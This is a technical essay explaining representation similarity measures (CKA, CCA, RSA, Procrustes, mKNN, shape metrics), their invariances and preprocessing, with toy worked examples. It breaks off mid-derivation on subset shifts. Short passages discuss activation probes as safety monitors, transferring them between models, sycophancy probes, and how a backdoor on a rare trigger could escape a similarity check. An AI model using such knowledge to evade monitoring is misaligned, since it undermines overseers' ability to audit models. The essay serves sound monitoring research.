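# What representation similarity measures ignore, and what that does to claims that AI models converge

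## Comparing the insides of two networks

A representation similarity measure is a formula that takes the internal activity of two neural networks on the same inputs and returns a single number for how alike the networks are. Some measures come from statistics and neuroscience, and others from machine learning. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) list more than thirty in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. Two measures can give conflicting results for the same pair of networks, because each leaves out some differences and weights others heavily.

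Researchers use similarity scores to argue that separately built models come to represent the world in similar ways, and to measure how much further training changed a model. A related line of work compares two models' internals to find out what the training added. In each case, the choice of formula can determine the answer in advance.

### Activations as a matrix

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called the layer's activations. Each position in the list is a dimension (or, loosely, a neuron). If we run a set of inputs through the network and record one layer's activations for each, we get a matrix with one row per input and one column per dimension. This matrix is the layer's *representation*. It depends on the inputs as well as the model, so the same layer has a different representation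 on legal contracts than on nursery rhymes.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fed 450 short prompts to several language models, including Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Like nearly all current language models, Llama is a transformer. Its layers pass information through a residual stream, which is the running sum of the earlier layers' outputs. Tsatsos recorded that sum after each layer and averaged it over the last eight word-pieces of each prompt. For Llama, this gives a matrix of 450 rows and 4,096 columns at every layer.

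Nobody can picture 4,096 dimensions, so this example uses two. The network represents four inputs as the points (2,0), (-2,0), (0,1) and (0,-1), which form the corners of a diamond twice as wide as it is tall.

*Centring* means subtracting each column's mean, so that the average activation is zero. The toy columns already average zero and centring leaves them alone.

The *Gram matrix* is the table of dot products between every pair of inputs. To get a dot product, multiply the matching coordinates of two rows and add up the results. For the toy data the table is:

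```
 4  -4   0   0
-4   4   0   0
 0   0   1  -1
 0   0  -1   1
```

The first two inputs point in opposite directions, which gives the -4, and both are at right angles to the other two, which gives the zeros. The table has one row and one column per input, however many dimensions the layer has, so we can compare Gram matrices from a narrow network and a wide one entry by entry.

*Principal components* are directions in which the activations vary, ranked by how much of the variance each accounts for. In the toy data, the first component is horizontal and the second is vertical. The squared horizontal coordinates add up to 8 and the squared vertical ones to 2, so the first component accounts for 80% of the variance and the second for 20%.

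### Why neurons do not line up

Two networks often can't be compared column by column, neuron 1 against neuron 1, because they have different numbers of columns. For example, the models that Tsatsos used have residual streams of 3,584, 4,096 or 5,120 dimensions.

Even when two networks have the same width, their neurons can't be matched by number, because the numbering is arbitrary. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) describes which changes to a transformer leave what it computes unchanged. In a feed-forward layer, one weight matrix produces the neurons' inputs, a simple function acts on each neuron separately, and a second matrix combines the results. If the neurons are reordered, and the rows of the first matrix and the columns of the second are reordered to match, every output stays exactly the same.

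The residual stream allows more than shuffling. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, drew a random rotation and multiplied it, or its inverse, into every weight matrix that reads from or writes to the stream of a small transformer. Every coordinate of the stream was now different. The model's prediction error barely moved, and by less than it moves when one retrains the model from a new random start. (They had first replaced the model's normalisation step with one that depends only on a vector's length. Theus and colleagues show how to rewrite the standard step in that form.)

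Evidence from small models suggests that training does not steer every network's residual stream to the same coordinates. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter research model, that differ only in their random start. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each activation from a few directions in a learned dictionary, on one copy and applied it to another. It did worse than guessing the average activation. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two copies, using one batch of activations, the same autoencoder worked almost as well as it had on the first copy. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. McCann leaves open whether this holds above ten billion parameters.

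Feed-forward neurons are better candidates for matching between networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) distinguishes layers with a privileged basis, where something in the architecture makes the individual axes special, from layers without one. Feed-forward layers have a privileged basis because they apply a function to each neuron separately. Even so, few neurons have a counterpart in another network. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, correlated every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met the threshold for firing on the same inputs as some neuron in the other models.

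Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, use a looser test, in which two neurons match if each is the other's best-correlated partner. Between two training runs of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, 517 of 3,072 neurons matched, about 17%. At 410 million parameters, 5,178 of 98,304 matched, about 5%. Dravid and colleagues attribute the drop to networks having more features to represent than neurons. The most important features get a neuron to themselves, and the rest end up in mixtures that differ in every training run. If that is right, two networks can hold the same features and still fail a neuron-by-neuron comparison almost completely.

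### The transformations

The table lists the ways of altering a representation that matter for similarity scores, with the toy data after each one.

| Transformation | Picture | The four toy inputs afterwards | Distances between inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Relabel the axes | (0,2), (0,-2), (1,0), (-1,0) | Same |
| Orthogonal transformation | Turn or mirror the whole cloud of points | Turned by 45°: (1.41,1.41), (-1.41,-1.41), (-0.71,0.71), (0.71,-0.71) | Same |
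| Isotropic scaling | Zoom in or out | Times 3: (6,0), (-6,0), (0,3), (0,-3) | All tripled |
| Invertible linear transformation | Stretch, squeeze or slant the cloud without flattening it | Height doubled: (2,0), (-2,0), (0,2), (0,-2) | Changed unevenly |
| Common shift | Slide the whole cloud | Plus (3,0): (5,0), (1,0), (3,1), (3,-1) | Same |
| Subset shift | Slide part of the cloud | Plus (3,0) on the first and third inputs: (5,0), (-2,0), (3,1), (0,-1) | Changed unevenly |

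Permutations are a special case of orthogonal transformations. Orthogonal transformations and isotropic scaling are both special cases of invertible linear transformations. The two shifts are separate from these. Centring undoes a common shift but not a subset shift. For example, centring the last row of the table moves the points to (3.5,0), (-3.5,0), (1.5,1) and (-1.5,-1), which is a different shape from the original diamond. Klabunde and colleagues include the common shift, under the name of translation, among the six standard groups of transformations, but they do not include the subset shift.

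Before the stretch, the nearest neighbour of (0,1) is (0,-1), at distance 2, and the other two points are at distance 2.24. After it, (0,-1) is the furthest point, at distance 4. The stretch need not change what the network does, because the next layer can halve its weights on the second coordinate and get the same result. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind, which applied an invertible linear map to the hidden layer of a working classifier and the inverse map to the weights that follow. All predictions stayed the same, and the raw output scores moved by at most 0.000015, but the cosine similarities between inputs (the cosines of the angles between their rows) and the lists of nearest neighbours changed.

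### Invariance and its price

A score is *invariant* to a transformation if applying that transformation to the activations leaves the score unchanged. Its *sensitivity* to a transformation is how much the score changes. Both concepts are needed because a score that is not invariant to either of two transformations can drop slightly under one and sharply under the other. A table that lists only invariances does not show this difference.

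Every usable similarity score needs some invariances, which are changes to a network that don't affect the score. Without them, a network would count as different from a copy of itself with the neurons reordered. But the score can't detect any difference covered by its invariances, however large.

Researchers disagree about how much a similarity measure should ignore. Some want it to be unaffected by any invertible linear transformation, because the next layer could undo the change. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, which introduced CKA as a score for comparing neural networks, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue that this ignores too much. They prove that when a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, any such measure gives the same result for every full-rank representation, meaning one in which no input's row is a weighted sum of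 the others.

The square case shows why. Let X and Y be the representations of four inputs in two different four-dimensional layers, both of full rank. Then X has an inverse, and the linear map A = X⁻¹Y is invertible and turns X into Y exactly, because XA = XX⁻¹Y = Y. A score that is invariant to A must therefore give the same result for X and Y, whatever they contain. Such a map is easier to find when the layers are wider. The theorem applies to the Llama matrix above, which has 4,096 dimensions and only 450 prompts.

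Kornblith and colleagues also argue that the relative variance along different directions is meaningful. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns fastest along the directions of greatest variance, and networks trained from different random starts develop similar large principal components. They conclude that a similarity score should be invariant to orthogonal transformations and isotropic scaling, but not to any broader class of linear maps.

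I find that a sensible default, but it has its own bill.

Rotation-invariant measures ignore the information that individual axes carry. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, found that the neuron axes of separately trained vision networks line up better than chance. Elhage and colleagues observed outsized values in a few coordinates even in the residual stream, where theory gives no coordinate a special role. They tentatively attributed these values to the optimiser, which adjusts each weight separately. Measures that are invariant to isotropic scaling also ignore overall magnitude, so if fine-tuning doubled every activation in a layer, the score would not reflect the change.

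*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that a score's invariances implicitly fix the family of predictors for which two representations count as equivalent. A linear classifier with free choice of weights can do equally well on the toy data before and after the stretch, but a nearest-neighbour lookup cannot. Whether the two versions are "similar" therefore depends on which of these uses matters.

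### Three kinds of claim

A convergence claim is a claim that different models arrive at similar representations. The boldest is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of reality. This matters in practice for AI safety because developers monitor models with probes, small classifiers that detect signs of, say, a harmful request in a model's activations. A probe works in one model's coordinates, so a new model normally needs new labelled data and a new probe. If models share representations, a monitor built for one might work on another.

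A probe trained on one model's representations sometimes works on another's. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each input by its angles to a fixed set of example inputs, which gives all the models a shared coordinate system. Probes moved between models this way kept on average at least 85% of their performance above chance, though some transfers failed. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) instead uses 600 neutral sentences to fit a rotation between models. Its simplest probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their performance on three tasks that concern the prompt itself. Sycophancy probes, which predict whether the model will switch its answer to please the user, did much worse. More flexible maps fitted the neutral sentences better than the rotation did, but the probes transferred less well,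 so a closer match between representations did not produce a better monitor.

Claims about the amount of change compare a model before and after fine-tuning. It is risky for an auditor to infer from a large score that something needs checking, or from a small one that earlier safety tests still apply. Tsatsos found that in models developers had trained further from a common base, the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the old probe, applied unchanged, separated the original set of prompts about as well as before. A small score can mislead because a backdoor that acts only on a rare trigger phrase may leave the activations on ordinary prompts almost untouched, and a score computed on those prompts would then miss it.

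Model diffing compares the internals of two related models to find what training changed, such as a new concept, a weakened refusal or a hidden trigger. A single similarity score is not enough for this, since the auditor wants to know what the difference is. Invariances still matter, because the auditor cannot find a kind of difference that the comparison ignores.

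## The measures and the differences each one ignores

Most similarity scores are a few lines of arithmetic. We can see how they differ by running all of them on the diamond of four inputs from the previous section and on two altered copies of it.

| Representation | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2,0) | (-2,0) | (0,1) | (0,-1) |
| Stretched | (2,0) | (-2,0) | (0,2) | (0,-2) |
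| Swapped | (2,1) | (-2,1) | (0,-1) | (0,-1) |

The stretched copy doubles the vertical coordinate, which a later layer can undo. The swapped copy keeps the horizontal coordinate but replaces the vertical one with an unrelated column of numbers. This puts inputs 3 and 4 at the same point, so no later layer can tell them apart. Each column in all three representations averages zero.

In the formulas below, X and Y are two representations with n rows each. Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A.

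### CKA and RSA

Linear CKA compares two Gram matrices. Centre the columns of X and Y, then compute the Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Multiply each entry of K by the matching entry of L and add up the products. Finally, divide by ‖K‖ times ‖L‖, which puts the result between 0 and 1. The same number comes out of a formula that uses columns instead of pairs of inputs, and is cheaper when there are more inputs than dimensions:

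```
CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)
```

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains CKA as the cosine of the angle between two centred Gram matrices, each read as one long list of numbers. For the original and the stretched copy, the products of matching entries add up to 80 and the norms are √68 and √128, so CKA is 0.86. For the original and the swapped copy, it is 64 / (√68 · √80), or 0.87. The harmless stretch scores slightly lower than the swap that merges two inputs because CKA weights each direction by its variance, and the original has little variance in the vertical direction.

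Kernel CKA replaces the dot product with another measure of closeness, usually the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(-d²/2σ²). Here d is the distance between two inputs, and σ, the bandwidth, sets how fast closeness falls as d grows. Kernel CKA then centres the rows and columns of both tables and takes the cosine as before. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs. With σ equal to the median, the toy example scores 0.92 for the stretch and 0.87 for the swap.

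*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) comes from neuroscience. For each representation, list the dissimilarity of every pair of inputs, which gives n(n-1)/2 numbers. Then correlate the two lists. The original recipe uses one minus the Pearson correlation between two rows as the dissimilarity, and Spearman's rank correlation to compare the lists. Many researchers use Euclidean distance for the first step instead. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, note that RSA on distances becomes equivalent to CKA with one extra centring step. (This works for squared distances if we compare the centred tables by their cosine, without ranking.)

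In the toy case, inputs 3 and 4 are the closest pair in the original but tie for the furthest apart in the stretched copy. With Euclidean distances, the rank correlation between the original and the stretched copy is exactly 0. In the swapped copy, the distances change but the pairs keep the same order, so its rank correlation with the original is 1.

### CCA and its variants

To identify patterns shared by both representations, CCA finds one set of weights for the columns of X and one for the columns of Y so that the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible. This correlation is ρ₁. CCA then repeats the search among weighted sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones to get ρ₂, ρ₃ and so on, up to ρₚ, where p is the width of the narrower representation.

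In practice nobody searches. Centre both matrices, and replace the columns of each with perpendicular columns of length one that span the same space. Call the results Qx and Qy. The singular values of QxᵀQy (the factors by which that matrix stretches space along its principal directions) are the canonical correlations. Two summaries are common:

```
mean CCA         = (ρ₁ + ... + ρₚ) / p
mean squared CCA = (ρ₁² + ... + ρₚ²) / p
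```

Mean CCA and mean squared CCA can differ a lot. If every correlation is 0.5, mean CCA is 0.5 and mean squared CCA is 0.25. They agree in the toy case because the correlations with the original are 1 and 1 for the stretched copy and 1 and 0 for the swapped copy, so both measures give 1 for the stretched copy and 0.5 for the swapped copy.

SVCCA (singular vector CCA) keeps only enough of each representation's strongest principal components to explain a fixed share of the variance, usually 99%, on the assumption that the rest are mostly noise. It then takes the mean CCA of the components it kept. All the toy components survive this cut. But if we squashed the original to a tenth of its height, the vertical direction would carry only 0.25% of the variance. SVCCA would drop it, and a disagreement about inputs 3 and 4 could no longer affect the score.

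PWCCA (projection-weighted CCA) takes a weighted average of all the correlations. The weight of ρᵢ depends on how much of X the i-th canonical variable, hᵢ, accounts for, measured by summing the absolute values of the dot products of hᵢ with each column of X. PWCCA is asymmetric because the weights come from only one of the two representations. The swap scores 0.67 if the weights come from the original and 0.59 if they come from the swapped copy.

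### Procrustes, matched cosines and shared neighbours

Orthogonal Procrustes distance lays one representation on top of the other and measures the gap that remains. It is the smallest value of ‖XQ - Y‖ over all orthogonal matrices Q. An exact solution exists. Decompose XᵀY into its singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, and the best Q is UVᵀ. The distance follows without applying Q at all:

```
distance² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² - 2 · (sum of the singular values of XᵀY)
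```

On the raw toy data, the distance from the original is 1.41 for the stretched copy and 2.45 for the swapped one. If we first divide each matrix by its norm, the distances fall to 0.32 and 0.73.

Cosine similarity of matched inputs is a simpler measure that averages, over all inputs, the cosine of the angle between an input's row in X and its row in Y. It needs equal widths and coordinates that mean the same thing in both models, so it suits comparing a model with its fine-tuned copy. For unrelated models, researchers can fit the Procrustes rotation before taking cosines. The stretch scores 1 because it doesn't change the direction of any row, while the swap scores 0.45.

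mKNN keeps only the information about who is near whom. Find each input's k nearest neighbours in X and in Y, count how many the two lists share, divide by k, and average over inputs. With k = 2 and Euclidean distance, the stretched copy scores 0.75. The swapped copy scores 1 if we break ties the same way in both representations. With only four inputs these numbers are poor evidence, since unrelated representations would average k/(n-1), here 0.67, by a result that Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

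Klabunde and colleagues define a Jaccard version of mKNN, which divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists combined. If an input's two lists of 10 neighbours share 5, it contributes 0.5 to mKNN and 0.33 to the Jaccard version, so their scores are not interchangeable.

| Measure | Original vs stretched | Original vs swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.87 |
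| RBF CKA | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Mean CCA, mean squared CCA, SVCCA | 1 | 0.50 |
| PWCCA (weights from the original) | 1 | 0.67 |
| Procrustes distance, normalised (lower is closer) | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| RSA (Euclidean distances, rank correlation) | 0 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity of matched inputs | 1 | 0.45 |
| mKNN, k = 2 | 0.75 | 1 |

On these data, the stretched copy is the closer match by CCA but the more distant one by RSA, so a researcher could support either conclusion by choosing the measure, without making any arithmetic error.

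### Invariances in the formula and invariances in the preprocessing

The next table lists which transformations leave each score unchanged. "Yes" means the formula alone guarantees the invariance. "If" means the invariance depends on a preprocessing step or a setting. Rescaling of single inputs means multiplying each row by its own positive number.

| Measure | Common shift | Isotropic scaling | Orthogonal | Invertible linear | Rescaling of single inputs |
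|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | If centred | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| RBF CKA | Yes | If σ follows the median distance | Yes | No | No |
| Mean and mean squared CCA | If centred | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SVCCA | If centred | Yes | Yes | If the cut keeps the same subspace | No |
| PWCCA, weights from X | If centred | Yes | For Y only | For Y only | No |
| Procrustes distance | If centred | If normalised | Yes | No | No |
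| RSA, Euclidean distances and ranks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| RSA, correlations and ranks | If centred | Yes | No | No | Yes, unless centred |
| Cosine of matched inputs | If centred | Yes | If aligned first | No | Yes, unless centred or aligned |
| mKNN, Euclidean | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| mKNN, cosine | If centred | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, unless centred |

Preprocessing can add invariances that the table doesn't show. If we first scale every row to length one, every measure ignores the rescaling of single inputs. If we whiten the data, which means rotating and rescaling them until every direction has the same variance, any score with a "yes" under "orthogonal" also ignores invertible linear transformations. Linear CKA on whitened data equals mean squared CCA times a factor that depends on the two widths.

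Centring can also remove an invariance. The cosine between two raw rows is unaffected by their lengths. Centring subtracts the average row, which depends on the lengths of all the rows, so scaling up one input's activations changes the centred cosine.

RSA with correlations is invariant to a translation only when the translation adds the same number to every coordinate. For example, the rows (1,2,3) and (3,2,1) have a correlation of -1, but adding the vector (10,0,0) to both changes it to 0.98. The entry for this measure therefore differs from the usual account. Klabunde and colleagues, for instance, write that correlation makes RSA invariant to translations.

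The "if" entries are easy to overlook, and they can outweigh the differences under study. Without preprocessing, the Procrustes distance between the original diamond and a copy shifted three units to the right is 6, and the distance to a copy three times as large is 6.3. Both are more than twice the distance to the swapped copy, though the diamond's shape has not changed. Centring and dividing by the norm bring both distances to zero. Shifts also affect CKA if we apply the short formula without centring, and the shifted diamond then scores 0.19 against the original instead of 1.

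Papers do not always spell out steps such as centring. An appendix to *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) gives the short CKA formula and lists its invariances, but it mentions centring only in the measure's name and refers readers to Kornblith and colleagues for details. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) derives separate formulas for centred and uncentred alignment on one family of four-neuron representations, indexed by an angle. Comparing the representations at 0 and 45 degrees gives 0.82 with either formula. Comparing those at 0 and 15 degrees gives 0.96 with centring and 0.94 without, and the gap could be much larger for data far from the origin.

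A measure's name is also an unreliable guide to what it ignores. Kang and colleagues reduce each representation to its top ten components and label the result CCA, though they tell the reader that it is really SVCCA. Someone who relied on the label in their plots would wrongly assume that the measure is invariant to all invertible linear maps. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 24 measures, addresses this problem by listing the preprocessing each measure requires. It treats orthogonal Procrustes, the Procrustes size-and-shape distance and the angular shape metric as three separate measures, although all three fit the same kind of rotation.

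### Distances and shape metrics

The quantity 1 - CKA is not a true distance between networks, though it can be treated as one to draw a map of many models or sort them into clusters. It violates the triangle inequality, which requires that the direct route from A to C is never longer than the route through B.

Suppose network A separates only the first two of four inputs, placing them at (2,0), (-2,0), (0,0) and (0,0). Network C separates only the last two, placing the four at (0,0), (0,0), (0,2) and (0,-2). Let B be the stretched diamond, which separates both pairs. B has a CKA of 0.71 with both A and C, but the CKA between A and C is 0. If we define distance as 1 - CKA, the distances from A to B and from B to C add up to about 0.59, while the distance from A to C is 1. A clustering program could therefore group A and C together because both are near B, even though their CKA with each other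 is 0.

One minus CKA violates the triangle inequality here because CKA is a cosine. For small angles, one minus the cosine grows roughly with the square of the angle, so two short steps can add up to less than one long one. Taking the arccosine of CKA gives the angles themselves, which are 45, 45 and 90 degrees and satisfy the inequality.

Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, build a family of proper distances on this idea. A researcher chooses a preprocessing map, such as centring, that turns X and Y into X' and Y', and a set of allowed alignments, such as all permutations or all orthogonal matrices. The distance is the smallest gap, or the smallest angle, between X' and any allowed alignment of Y'. The proof that these are proper distances requires the alignments to preserve distances and to form a group, so that every alignment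 has an inverse and the order of the two networks does not matter.

Invertible linear maps do not preserve distances, so they cannot serve as alignments. Williams and colleagues account for them in preprocessing instead, using a parameter α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the data are only centred, which gives an angular version of Procrustes distance. At α = 0 the data are fully whitened, which gives the arccosine of mean CCA. In the toy case, the stretched copy is 18 degrees from the original and the swapped copy is 43 degrees from it at α = 1. At α = 0 the angles are 0 and 60 degrees. According to Klabunde and colleagues, the measure is invariant to isotropic scaling at both endpoints but not at values of α between them.

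Violations of the triangle inequality occur in real data. Williams and colleagues checked one minus a regularised mean canonical correlation on recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain, and found violations in 17 of 1,128 pairs. RSA with rank correlation produced violations in 14. The rate was much higher among artificial networks, at 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs in one early layer. The effect on conclusions was moderate, as hierarchical clusterings of the brain regions with and without the correction were about 85% similar.

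Shape metrics are useful for comparing two models because they make preprocessing part of the definition, even though the triangle inequality matters little in that case. Every value of α yields a valid metric, so researchers must still decide which preprocessing is right. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) sets α to 0 because this adds invariances and makes layers of different shapes and types easier to compare. A researcher who cares about the relative size of principal components would set α to 1 and could get a different answer from the same activations.

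### Which differences a score should ignore

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should ignore rotations but not stretches, because rotations are accidents of the random starting weights while stretches are part of what the network learned. If a network starts from random weights with no preferred direction, inserting a fixed rotation between two layers doesn't change the distribution of possible training runs. Inserting a fixed stretch does, because training is faster along directions with more variance.

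They add that the distances between inputs inside a trained network, which a stretch distorts, are useful in practice. Image style transfer, for example, relies on them. A score that ignored all stretches would also give the same value to a pair of networks that agree only in their largest principal components and a pair that agree only in their smallest.

If a score that ignores rotations and reflections also ignored a separate scale for each neuron, rather than only isotropic scaling, it would ignore every invertible linear map. This is because any invertible linear map is a rotation or reflection, followed by a rescaling of each axis, followed by another rotation or reflection.

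To test the argument, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random starts. For each layer of one copy, they checked whether the most similar layer of another copy was the one at the same depth. It was 99.3% of the time when they measured similarity with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, 15.1% with the best CCA variant, and 1.4% with mean CCA.

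That result was a major reason CKA became the default, but it only partly holds for transformers. In the same paper, every measure scored respectably on the same test with translation models of 12 sublayers. On activations taken after the residual addition, mean squared CCA identified 95.2% of the sublayers and linear CKA 73.6%. RBF CKA reached 98.1% with σ at 0.4 of the median distance. These activations are the closest to what researchers compare in language models today, so the image-classifier result is weak support for preferring linear CKA there.

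The rival principle is that a score should ignore exactly those differences that the next layer can undo. This favours CCA if we assume the next layer can undo every invertible linear map.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* that fewer transformations qualify if we also require that the altered network could have produced the activations itself. The common activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Rotating the outputs of a ReLU layer by 45 degrees moves the point (0,1) to (-0.71, 0.71), which no ReLU layer can output. So Godfrey and colleagues ask which linear maps we can apply before the activation function and exactly compensate for after it. For ReLU, these are permutations of neurons combined with positive rescalings of each neuron. Only permutations qualify for a sigmoid function,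 while every invertible linear map qualifies if there is no activation function.

They tested this on a small image classifier. They transformed the input to one activation layer, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. A random permutation with rescaling reduced accuracy significantly less than a random rotation did. In another experiment, they joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a connecting layer restricted to permutations and rescalings. At most layers, the joined network lost less than about 10% accuracy. An unrestricted linear connection lost even less, so permutations and rescalings account for much, but not all, of the difference between separately trained networks.

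The two principles overlap only partly. Kornblith and colleagues ignore rotations, which a ReLU network cannot compensate for, but count the rescaling of single neurons, which it can. A score that ignored everything either principle ignores would have to ignore all invertible linear maps, because rotations and single-neuron rescalings together generate them. That score would amount to CCA, which Kornblith and colleagues set out to replace. For ReLU layers, Godfrey and colleagues offer versions of CKA and Procrustes distance that ignore only permutations and positive rescalings.

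### Invariances as a choice of decoder

More recent work interprets similarity measures in terms of decoders, meaning anything that reads information out of activations, such as a later layer or a probe. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that CKA and CCA both measure how closely the outputs of two sets of linear decoders match.

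Linear CKA and mean squared CCA both measure how closely the predictions of two linear decoders agree, where one is the best fit to X and the other the best fit to Y. Both decoders predict the same target, a list of n numbers, one for each input. Agreement is the dot product of their predictions, averaged over random targets drawn so that no pattern is more likely than another, and then normalised. The result is linear CKA if the decoders are fitted with a penalty on large weights, and mean squared CCA if the penalty is on large outputs.

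The two scores differ on the toy data because they use different penalties. A decoder needs large weights to produce a strong signal from a direction with little variance. Under the weight penalty, its output for the original diamond is four times as strong when the target follows the horizontal coordinate as when it follows the vertical one. Under the output penalty, the decoder recovers both targets at full strength, and the swapped copy's missing vertical coordinate halves the score. Procrustes distance is stricter than either score. Harvey and colleagues prove that a small Procrustes distance guarantees similar decoder outputs on average, but that similar outputs do not in general guarantee a small distance.

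*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* turns its link between invariances and predictors into a score. Within a chosen family of maps, one map best predicts Y from X and another best predicts X from Y. The score is the share of variance explained in whichever direction is lower. For the stretched diamond, the score is 0.80 if the family contains only rotations and reflections, 0.90 if it also includes isotropic scaling, and 1 if it includes any linear map with a shift. For the swapped copy, the scores for the same three families are 0.40, 0.53 and 0.67. Enlarging the family can never lower the score, and this ordering held in all 12,459 comparisons between layers of trained image networks.

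The standard measures fit this scheme approximately. Across fully connected networks, the score for rotations with isotropic scaling accounted for 94% of the variation in CKA, 91% in RSA and 65% in SVCCA. In the paper, these measures serve as empirical stand-ins, not exact estimators. The tests covered only supervised vision models and no transformers, so the match is unproven for language models.

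All of these scores also combine many possible decoding targets into one number, while a safety monitor usually needs only one target. Harvey and colleagues' calculation can also be applied to a single target, such as telling input 3 from input 4. A decoder can do this from the original diamond. On the swapped copy, the best decoder for this target outputs zero for every input, so the two representations have zero agreement on it even though their CKA is 0.87.

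## Shifts: moving all inputs or only some

Adding the same vector to a layer's activations for every input leaves most similarity scores unchanged. When the activations shift for only some inputs, the scores differ sharply from one another, and CKA can fall from 1 to nearly 0 even if a later layer gives the same output as before.

### Common shifts

Adding (10,0) to every point of the diamond gives (12,0), (8,0), (10,1) and (10,-1). Linear CKA and CCA between the original and the shifted copy are both 1, and the centred Procrustes distance is 0. But the raw cosines between matched points are 1, -1, 0.10 and 0.10. Their mean is 0.05, so by this measure the two representations are barely similar.

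Centring causes the difference. Kernel alignment, the predecessor of CKA, is sensitive to the mean of the kernel, and according to *The Confidence Score* (2026), CKA includes centring to remove that limitation.

Shifting all inputs by the same vector can also raise raw cosines. If we add (10,0) to every row of both the original diamond and the swapped copy, their mean cosine rises from 0.45 to 0.99, even though the swapped copy's vertical coordinates are still wrong. The cosine rises because all eight rows now point in nearly the same direction.

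Ignoring a common shift makes sense when a later layer can cancel it. In Kornblith and colleagues' formulation, a fully connected layer multiplies the activations by a weight matrix W and adds a bias β. If the activations for every input shift by the vector b, changing the bias to β - bW restores the original output. Two networks can therefore compute the same function even if their average activations are far apart. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) defines invariance to translation so that each model can be shifted by its own constant vector, which suits separately trained models.

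Klabunde and colleagues say one might treat shifted representations as equivalent if the angles between inputs are of no concern, since a shift changes those angles. This condition matters for language models. The normalisation step in a transformer rescales each input's activations according to their size, and a shift changes that size by a different factor for each input. Some models, including the Llama family, also have no bias terms, so a later layer may have no simple way to cancel the shift.

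A shift can cause errors even where a bias could cancel it, because the bias may not have been changed. Suppose a monitor flags an input when its horizontal coordinate exceeds 1. It flags only the first input on the original diamond but all four on the shifted copy, though CKA between the two is 1. The monitor still ranks the inputs in the same order, so a new threshold would fix it, but the CKA score doesn't show that one is needed. Fine-tuning can cause the same problem, because it can leave a nearly constant shift in a model's activations.

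This can easily affect a conclusion, as a recent study of satellite-image models shows. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the outputs of frozen image models, then applied the probes, unchanged, to images with simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur. They computed CKA between each model's activations on the clean and corrupted images. CKA averaged about 0.82 for models pretrained on satellite or aerial images and about 0.61 for models pretrained on everyday photographs. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that models in the first group "barely move under corruption", and suggest that the probes stay overconfident because the activations change little while accuracy falls.

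CKA would be just as high if all the activations had moved together. Cloud brightens many images similarly, so a common shift is plausible here. It would add a constant to each of the probe's class scores, which could push many images towards the same wrong class with high confidence. Lehmann and colleagues note in their methods that CKA can stay high when every point has moved, and they record the cosine between each image's clean and corrupted activations to check for this. They also call their evidence correlational. The claim that the activations stayed in place still has to rest on the per-image measurements, because CKA cannot distinguish the two explanations.

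### Subset shifts and the limit of CKA

Centring cannot undo a shift that affects only some inputs. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens to linear CKA in this case. They take a centred representation X, make a copy, and move some of the copy's inputs by a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between X and the copy approaches a fixed value:

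```
limit of CKA = r/(1-r) · ‖m‖²/s · √PR
```

The terms are as follows.

- r is the share of inputs that did not move.
- m is the average activation of those unmoved inputs, so ‖m‖² measures how far their centre lies from the centre of the whole cloud.
- s is the average squared length of all the rows of X, which equals its total variance.
- PR is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions the representation really uses.

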